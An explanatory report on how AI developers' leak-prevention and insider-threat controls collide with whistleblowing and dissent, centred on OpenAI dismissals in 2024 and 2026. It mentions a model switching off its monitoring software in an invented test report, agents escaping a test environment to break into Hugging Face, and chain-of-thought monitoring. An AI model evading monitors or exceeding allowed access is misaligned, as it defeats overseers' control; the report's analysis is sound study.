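# Insider-threat controls, whistleblowing and employee dissent at AI developers

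## Why can leak prevention silence people who report dangers?

An insider threat is harm that someone with authorised access does to an organisation, deliberately or through carelessness. Advanced AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have unusual reason to fear it, because their most valuable assets are easy to take. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid to train it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design or train a model. Some can be stated in a sentence, so an engineer can remember one and leave without copying anything.

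To prevent leaks, AI developers monitor their staff and limit what each employee can see. But staff are also best placed to notice that a model behaved dangerously in a test, or that the company's public account of its tests is wrong. An employee who wants to report such a problem has to find the relevant information and tell somebody, and she will probably want to keep proof. Thieves do much the same, so a security team watching for them will see her do it.

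### Two cases from 2026

AI developers face a real risk of theft by insiders. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers that train its AI models. According to the indictment, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Prosecutors said he was also discussing a senior post at a Chinese start-up during this time. They said he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China pitching a company of his own.

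A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He wrote that the evidence was "insufficient for a rational jury" to find that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). In the same ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). At the sentencing twelve days later, however, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and gave Ding one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

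The seven trade-secret convictions stand, and Ding was appealing as of October 2026 (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). His lawyers argued at trial that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

The other case is still open. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives met. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest on 9 October of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He is charged with using a device to intercept oral communications. A grand jury indicted him on that charge on 27 October,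 according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*.

Officials spoke of foreign threats from the start. In October, prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging Alfozan over WhatsApp to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. By November they had told the court they were "not aware" of any evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, and Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that Tse did not regard the case, as it then stood, as one about spying. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. He has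 pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

Nobody has yet proved anything against Alfozan, but somebody put a recorder in that room, and Ding took the files. A company in this position would be negligent if it did not monitor its staff.

### What an insider-threat program does

An insider-threat program is the staff, rules and monitoring tools that an organisation uses to prevent, detect and investigate insider harm. Security staff first decide who may open which files, enter which rooms and copy which data, usually giving people only the access their jobs require. At OpenAI, only executives and their assistants could book the room with the recorder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). Restricting access is probably the most effective way for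 a company to protect its secrets, but it also means that fewer people can see a bad test result. An employee who does see one may have no colleague with access to the same data who can tell her whether she has misread it.

Company systems also log who opened a file, who downloaded it and whose badge unlocked which door. Prosecutors built part of the complaint against Alfozan on roughly similar records. They cite his questions to a productivity tool about the rooms where company leaders and outside partners met, and closed-circuit footage of him near the conference room, which had no camera of its own at the time. The logging covers everyone long before anybody is under suspicion, so when someone takes an interest in an employee, they can search months of records of her work.

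Analysts or software search the logs for anomalies, such as a download far larger than usual, an upload to a private account, or a badge used while its owner is abroad. Security staff use the term "indicators" for behaviours and circumstances that they treat as signs of raised risk. Many anomalies have ordinary explanations, such as a new laptop or a deadline, so somebody has to find out which ones matter.

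Investigators usually start from a pattern of activity and try to identify the person behind it by reading messages, examining devices and interviewing people. When they are trying to find out who passed confidential information outside the company, this is called a leak investigation. In the Alfozan case, OpenAI's staff started from a physical device rather than an unusual pattern. By early October there was a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. OpenAI says it also used its own AI product to work out who had planted the device.

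The last step is discipline, which can mean a warning, loss of access, dismissal, a lawsuit or a call to the police. OpenAI dismissed the employee and referred the matter to the FBI. Managers normally make or approve disciplinary decisions, and they may be the same managers whose conduct an employee has reported.

### Whistleblowers and dissenters

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The choice of recipient greatly affects what can happen next and how widely secrets spread.

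An employee who reports a danger to management, or to the board of directors above it, keeps confidential information inside the company. Management can sometimes fix the fault the same day, but it can also suppress the report, particularly if the person who receives it caused the problem. A regulator can typically demand documents and impose penalties, if there is one with authority over the danger and staff who understand it. Legislators can hold hearings, summon executives and change the law, but they work slowly and partly in public. The press or the public can bring pressure within hours, but rival companies and foreign intelligence services can also read what is published.

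The law also treats these recipients differently. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal or any other harm an employer imposes because of the report. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, who received it and whether the reporter reasonably believed it, so a letter that qualifies when sent to a regulator may not qualify when sent to a newspaper. A protected channel is a reporting route that employers may not punish anyone for using.

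Much of the criticism inside AI companies is dissent rather than whistleblowing in this sense. An engineer dissents when she tells a meeting that the release date is reckless, signs an open letter, or resigns and says publicly that she no longer trusts the management. She needs no confidential material to do this. Disclosure gives the recipient new facts, and it may require confidential material because the recipient may be unable to believe or act on the claim without it. For example, saying that the company tests too little is dissent, while reporting that the model wrote working attack code in 31 of 50 trials last month is disclosure, and the document containing those numbers is almost certainly confidential.

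In principle, secrecy rules should restrict disclosure and leave dissent alone, but it is hard to tell from outside a conversation which of the two took place. Suppose an investigator learns that a known critic spent an hour on the phone with an outside researcher. If a secret can fit in one sentence, the investigator cannot tell just from knowing about the call whether the critic shared an opinion or revealed a design, and the critic cannot easily prove that she shared only opinions.

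### Three points of conflict

A spy and a whistleblower can leave similar traces. Either may open files outside their usual work, save copies beyond the employer's control, use encrypted messaging and contact outsiders. Their purposes differ, but logs don't record purpose. In the Ding case, the judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, even though prosecutors had the uploads, his start-up's own documents and an 11-day trial. An analyst responding to an alert has far less evidence. Some cases are easier to tell apart. Someone who sends a single test report to a lawyer does not look much like someone who uploads a thousand files over a year, and few whistleblowers need to hide a recording device in a conference room. But the number of files taken is an unreliable guide, because a careful thief takes few and a frightened employee who does not know what will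 count as proof may take many.

A leak investigation can expose an employee who lawfully reported a danger, even when nobody was looking for her. Suppose a newspaper publishes details of an unreleased model. Investigators list everyone who opened the relevant document, then check which of them have been in touch with outsiders. One employee on the list never spoke to the newspaper but lawfully wrote to a regulator last month. The investigators now know about her letter, and her manager may soon find out and can act on it without mentioning it. Such searches can also extend beyond office systems. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones during a leak inquiry in September 2026, and that the company then dismissed them for rule violations they deny.

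A genuine rule violation can also serve as a pretext, a stated reason for a decision that conceals the real one. A company with many secrets writes broad confidentiality rules, and people break broad rules in small ways. In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 employees, and 200 of them have at some time broken its rules by sending a work document to a private address. Twenty employees sign a letter that criticises the firm's safety tests. Management reviews those twenty, finds four who broke the rule, and dismisses them. Every finding in the review is accurate, but the other 196 employees who broke the rule keep their jobs because management reviewed only the people who signed the letter.

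Outsiders could tell whether the four lost their jobs for the emails or for the letter only if they knew how the firm treats people who send such emails and criticise nobody. They rarely have the records for that. Safety complaints can also be made in bad faith. A thief who learns that he is under investigation has every reason to file one, and an employer who could never discipline a critic could not enforce its security rules against anyone who chose to criticise it.

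Leak prevention can silence employees even when no one is dismissed. Employees know that the logs exist but can't know how managers will use them. Some who could lawfully speak will decide not to, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A scrupulous security team can cause this as well as a vindictive one, because employees may have no way to tell which they are dealing with.

### One employee's choices

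Ruth, an invented employee, evaluates models at an AI company. While looking for an old configuration file, she opens another team's folder and finds a test report she has never seen. In 14 of 200 runs, a model working on a coding task switched off the software that was monitoring it. The company's published safety document for this model lists zero such cases, based on an earlier set of runs. Someone has marked the unpublished report "invalid, test fault" without giving details. The label may be correct, since tests do go wrong, but Ruth cannot check it without talking to whoever marked the report.

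The access log already has an entry with her name on it. From here she can:

- say nothing, and assume that somebody more senior has dealt with it;
- ask the other team what the fault was, which may settle the matter in ten minutes, or may only alert them that she has seen the report;
- report it to her manager, to an internal hotline or to the board;
- take it to an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with continuing access inside the company, if there is one;
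- consult a lawyer of her own, who will want to know exactly what the report contains;
- write to a regulator, if one has authority over this kind of risk;
- write to a member of the legislature or to a committee's staff;
- give the result to a journalist, or publish it herself;
- dissent without disclosing anything, by arguing for better tests in general terms, or by resigning and saying that she has lost confidence in them.

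With most of these, she must also decide whether to keep a copy of the report. If she sends it to her private email, she has moved protected data out of the company's control without permission, which security staff call exfiltration whatever her reason. If she leaves it where it is and someone deletes it, she has only her word that it existed.

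## What was disputed in OpenAI's 2024 dismissals for leaking?

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information, the technology news site that broke the story, could not establish what either man was accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner later said that he had complained to the board about weak security, a route also open to Ruth in the example above, and had separately shown a document to researchers outside the company. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking, but he says his complaint to the board was a large part of the reason.

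### Aschenbrenner's account and OpenAI's replies

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. He gave most of his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior people, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident at the company, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

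OpenAI rejects Aschenbrenner's description of its security. Its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company had dealt with "this incident" and told the board about it before he joined, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. But she may have meant a different incident from the one he described. She was responding to a New York Times story, reprinted as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), about a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its technology from staff discussions. The Times took this to be the breach Aschenbrenner had alluded to. By his account, the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee, so OpenAI can't have dealt with it before hiring him. Either he has the order of events wrong or there were two incidents. An item previously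 linked in Patel's transcript was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, according to a footnote there, which doesn't identify the right one.

Aschenbrenner said that within days of his writing to the board, it was clear that OpenAI's leadership was very unhappy, and that human resources formally warned him for sharing the memo. He said someone in that department told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's public replies do not address the warning or the remark. Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner raised and that they "did not lead to his separation".

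Some months later a company lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that he says quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how much security advanced AI needed and whether the government should be involved. Aschenbrenner says the lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during "the board events". In November 2023 the board had dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and nearly all the staff had signed a letter that helped to bring him back. Aschenbrenner was one of the few who had not signed. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on his account, according to the news site Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

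The company then fired him. He said it had searched all his digital records from his time there and found the leak. The leak was a brainstorming document, more than six months old, about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He said that this was normal at OpenAI at the time, that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that outsiders could not open a link to internal slides.

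He said that when he and others pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential in the document, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He countered that in 2023 OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for its superalignment work. That answer is good but perhaps incomplete, because a public goal of solving a research problem in four years is not quite the same as an internal assumption about when AGI will arrive, even if most readers would infer one from the other.

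He said OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document, and objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders, including someone at a think tank. He also said the company told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the earlier warning over the memo. This contradicts what Bourgeois told the Times, unless OpenAI distinguishes between the concerns in the memo and his decision to send it to the board.

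### Was the leak a pretext?

Nobody disputes that Aschenbrenner sent the document out. If his account is right, however, the investigators started with him rather than with a leak. They questioned him about his opinions and loyalties, searched everything he had done on company systems, and found a document he had spent one day on half a year earlier. A search that wide will find something against many employees. The same problem arose in the invented firm where management looked for rule violations only among the people who had signed a critical letter.

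Parts of this have innocent explanations. An employer that asks who received a confidential document and gets no clear answer has reason to worry. Employers also routinely punish a second offence more severely than a first, so it is not strange that an earlier warning turned a reprimand into a dismissal. But the supposed first offence was sending a memo about security to the board, whose job is to supervise management. Nothing left the company, so it is hard to see how a warning for that protects any secret.

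If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI probably punished a small but real breach much more harshly because he had gone to the board. This would not strictly be a pretext, because he says OpenAI told him both reasons, though it told the staff only one. The difference might matter in court, since some whistleblower laws require only that a report contributed to the punishment.

Much of this account depends on Aschenbrenner's word. Zvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on the affair, that readers had heard only one side, and added that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. Aschenbrenner had an interest in how the story was told, because in the same month he published a long essay about the coming of AGI and launched an investment fund based on it. He also conceded that he had "ruffled some feathers" and could have been more diplomatic, and said it would have been reasonable for OpenAI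 to part with him openly over their disagreements.

Former colleagues remember Aschenbrenner differently. For *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Goldman (2025) interviewed more than a dozen people who knew him or the industry, and some described him as abrasive or politically clumsy. Two said they had overheard him tell the head of another AI company how many specialised AI chips OpenAI had. Both men deny it, and Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the dismissal, so it doesn't support OpenAI's case for firing him. Aschenbrenner declined to comment for her profile.

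Two kinds of record would do much to settle the dispute. The written warning would show what OpenAI objected to about the memo, and other records would show how it treated other employees who sent safety drafts to outsiders. The case for retaliation would be strong if employees did this "all the time", as Aschenbrenner says, and he alone lost his job. It would be much weaker if OpenAI disciplined others for the same thing who had never criticised it.

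Too little is public about Izmailov's case for it to serve as that comparison. The Information reported that he worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team, but not that he had written a memo, received a warning or complained to anyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggested that the dismissals might be connected to an earlier leak about an OpenAI project called Q*, but this was a guess based on the two men's jobs. Nothing Aschenbrenner says about himself shows whether OpenAI had a good reason to fire Izmailov.

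Aschenbrenner lost his job under the kind of rule that his own memo might have led OpenAI to tighten. He had complained that the company was too easy to steal from, and he has since argued for security as strong as a state's. An OpenAI manager could fairly say that someone who demands strict security should expect to live under it. But Aschenbrenner's memo was about model weights and algorithmic secrets, while the document, as he describes it, contained ideas about safety and a rough date. He could consistently want to protect the former and discuss the latter. The case does show that an employee who argues for tighter controls has no say in how managers later apply them.

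### The exit agreements

Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had offered him close to a million dollars in equity, a stake in the company, if he would sign an agreement on leaving. He said the equity was soon due to vest, meaning he would have worked long enough to earn it. He turned the offer down, telling Patel that "freedom is priceless," and outsiders know his side partly because he refused.

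Most people who left were in a harder position, because their equity had already vested. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reported that she had seen OpenAI's exit agreement. It forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars. According to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024), technology workers often accept lower salaries in return for equity, so for many this was most of their pay. Gizmodo reported that some had a week to decide whether to sign.

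OpenAI's confidentiality rules already covered its secrets. The non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, also restricted dissent, including true statements and opinions that revealed no secrets. A former employee who said only that she had lost confidence in the management would have been in breach. Protecting model weights from theft can't have been one of OpenAI's reasons for the clause.

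Altman apologised within days. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then obtained a termination letter, signed by Kwon, with instructions for departing employees to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". Gizmodo reported that Altman's signature was on some of the documents that provided for taking equity back.

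A signature doesn't prove that an executive read or remembered a clause, though it makes it harder to believe that they didn't know about it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in an April 2025 court declaration, saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025). The declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

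On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also said that it would drop the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release those already bound by it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had made the same promise in return (NBC Los Angeles carried the statement). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the company as releasing a majority of its past employees.

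### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and all four who were still there signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments did not, and that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it concentrates on illegal acts and many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

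1. A company will not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. It will provide a way for staff and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body, with anonymity that they can verify.
3. It will let them raise concerns with those recipients and with the public, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
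4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the third principle, the signatories conceded that an employer may keep its trade secrets even from a public that wants to know about danger. In the fourth, they also conceded that employees should not release confidential information needlessly, and should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they wanted to stay free to go to the public.

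The value of the concession on trade secrets depends on how the third and fourth principles interact. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by Saunders, one of the signatories, defines trade secrets as information about how a system works that would help another organisation to copy it. Confidential information is everything non-public, including internal arguments about safety. On his reading, the third principle lets employees disclose confidential information other than trade secrets, while the fourth covers all confidential information related to a concern. An employee might therefore publish even a trade secret without punishment if every other route has failed. Saunders wanted employees to disclose as little of this material as possible, and gave the example of someone who raises a concern through the proper process, gets no answer within 30 days,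 and then speaks to a reporter.

A company could object that the employee decides for herself when the process has failed, and that nobody can take back a trade secret once it is out. The signatories could answer that a company can avoid leaving that decision to employees by building a process they trust. Neither argument helps much when the evidence of danger is itself a trade secret, for example when a model behaves badly because of an unpublished training method.

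Aschenbrenner's memo is an easy case under these principles, since he showed it only to colleagues, senior staff and board members. His brainstorming document is harder to judge. By Saunders' definition, the planning date in it is probably not a trade secret, because it wouldn't help anyone build a model, but OpenAI could still call it confidential.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

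On 1 July 2024, after the May reversal, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets, about a formal complaint they had already filed. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive and asked the SEC to enforce its rule against impeding people who report to it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Their complaint concerned reports to a regulator, whereas the grievance in May was mainly about public criticism.

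Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who had obtained the letter, said OpenAI's policies appeared to "cast a chilling effect" on the right to speak up and to receive payment for protected disclosures. Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive wording, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The questions about permission matter most for somebody in Ruth's position, because an employee who must ask permission identifies herself to her employer before the regulator knows anything.

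No outcome of the complaint appears to have been made public. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential and often makes no announcement when it closes one without bringing charges, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the complaint, settled the matter informally or never opened an investigation.

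## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026?

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. They deny it, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI has not said what information it thinks they mishandled, and the three say they never got a written explanation. In Aschenbrenner's case, by contrast, the public knows which document he sent out. The only public evidence about the 2026 dismissals is the researchers' accounts, a few short company statements and some newspaper reporting.

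### What the three were arguing for

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. Researchers read this text, called the chain of thought, to see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. A design change could take away this ability, for example by letting a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve it. Wang and leaders from several AI companies were among the co-authors.

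By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing efforts to build models like that, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy with the company's secrets removed.

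Korbak disagreed with OpenAI over how much access to give outside investigators. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the attack and made Korbak METR's technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that METR and Redwood eventually got six days of access.

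Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She and several hundred colleagues also signed a petition that summer calling for slower AI development. All three researchers shared their views publicly. Zvi collected some of their posts on X, including one in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

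### The leak investigation

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused" but added that he worried about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. If the report was even partly right, somebody had given away an algorithmic secret that could be stated in one sentence.

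Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff the company was investigating the leak. Its security team interviewed Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some others, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

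OpenAI dismissed the researchers one day after staff found the audio recorder in the executives' conference room. The discovery can't have prompted the phone inspections, which came about a week earlier, but it may have made managers less lenient.

Published accounts leave it unclear whether the researchers could have refused to unlock their phones and kept their jobs. A personal phone may hold messages to a lawyer or a regulator.

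OpenAI could have suspected both that somebody gave Greenblatt a secret and that he then gave it to the press. Greenblatt denies that he was The Information's source and told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. That doesn't address whether somebody gave him a secret, but all three researchers say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak presumably means without permission, since helping METR to investigate was his job.

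The researchers also say they had no motive, because the article damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits. This is plausible, especially for Balesni, whose proposal needed executives' goodwill. However, someone who had lost patience with private persuasion might have hoped publicity would help. OpenAI's public reply to them, on 9 October, does not accuse any of the three of leaking to The Information.

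### Korbak's messages

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust because he "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), he later wrote on X that this referred to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. He says he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

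Korbak says disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that only a leaker would use them, but it doesn't fully answer OpenAI's complaint. Disappearing messages are hidden from the employer as well as from thieves, and an employer has some reason to want a record of what its staff tell an outside investigator. In their October letter, the researchers argue that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still making up its policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They do not mention Signal in the letter.

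No outsider can check what OpenAI's rules were in August, or whether anyone had told Korbak not to use Signal. The messages themselves may be unrecoverable. If so, neither OpenAI nor Korbak can use them to prove whether he gave away a secret.

### Balesni's proposal

Balesni says that OpenAI's leaders cited disappearing messages in his case too. But he was in touch with Greenblatt for a different reason, the proposal on model designs, and he says he had permission. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and understood that senior people supported the work. OpenAI did not say in its reply whether he had permission.

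Even if he did, it may not have been clear how much he could say. Anyone who proposes that companies avoid a certain design has to describe it, and a reader who knows the author works at OpenAI may guess why he is worried about it. Balesni could have removed every secret he noticed and still told an expert like Greenblatt roughly what OpenAI was considering. That would be an honest mistake, and OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of those.

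To judge this, an outsider would need the authorisation, the version of the proposal that Greenblatt received and the messages sent with it. Even the subject of the alleged breach is uncertain. The Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking the internal designs of its models. Bloomberg, as cited by Nolan, reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could mean something different or just be loose wording for the same thing.

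### Wang and the executive's email

OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, a reason with no obvious connection to Signal, Greenblatt or METR. By her account, she had permission to access the inbox to help with recruiting. She asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year before the dismissals, but its IT staff did not, and she could not do it herself. Her mail program mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message of the executive's, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. She says she did not share what was in the message.

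An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. This is puzzling because OpenAI's first statement on the dismissals cited its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", and repeated access was the reason it had given Wang. OpenAI has not explained the discrepancy. The spokeswoman may have meant that Wang was entitled to have access but not to use it as she did, or OpenAI may suspect her of doing something with what she read.

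Her case is probably the easiest of the three to settle for anyone with access to OpenAI's systems. Mail logs should show which of the executive's messages she opened and when, and IT records should show when she asked for her access to be removed. The number of messages she opened could be misleading, because she had permission to read some of them for recruiting and says she couldn't tell whose inbox a message belonged to. But the logs would at least show whether "repeatedly" is accurate.

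### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in embedded evaluators, and not to use their dismissals as a pretext for backing out. They also asked it not to make models any harder to monitor for as long as safety depends on monitoring, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed.

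They wrote that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that some of them were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in the matter, but frightened employees are unlikely to say so under their own names.

The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared "board-level memo". The researchers say OpenAI never raised this with them and that they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption.

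Before the letter was public, an OpenAI research executive told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. It agreed with the three researchers about monitoring and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Later that month the company spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

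An accusation this vague harms the researchers and gives them nothing specific to rebut. But OpenAI may have decent reasons for the vagueness. Zvi, who is mostly sympathetic to the three, accepts that an employer might be unable to explain a justified dismissal for legal, ethical and practical reasons. He also suggests that OpenAI may have learned from Aschenbrenner, who says the company told him exactly why it fired him, and that OpenAI looked worse when he repeated the explanation in public.

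### A security decision or retaliation?

OpenAI had lost a secret about its most advanced model, or feared that it had. It thought it knew who had passed the secret to the press, and it found that some of its staff had been writing to him on an unapproved app that erased the messages. Most security teams would take that seriously. Other companies guard the same kind of information closely. Anthropic promised METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, but it excluded model architectures because it thought they were especially likely to leak. If OpenAI had simply wanted to dismiss people who favour a slowdown, it could have chosen from many employees, since by the three researchers' count 394 of them signed the petition.

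But a company could frighten its critics without firing 394 people. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts. He points out that OpenAI gave each researcher a different and weak reason, fired all three at the same hour and then claimed a bigger breach that it would not describe. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, took the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous.

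The simultaneous meetings prove little, because an employer who believes that three people have broken its trust will not want the first to warn the others. A single investigation could also lead to different reasons for dismissal, as one would expect if it found different faults. It is more troubling that OpenAI looked for the source of a leak and then dismissed three prominent critics without publicly accusing any of them of that leak. Like the managers of the invented firm, OpenAI's investigators may have searched mainly among critics, though perhaps without meaning to. They were looking for people in contact with Greenblatt, a safety researcher, and OpenAI's own safety researchers were the most likely to know him.

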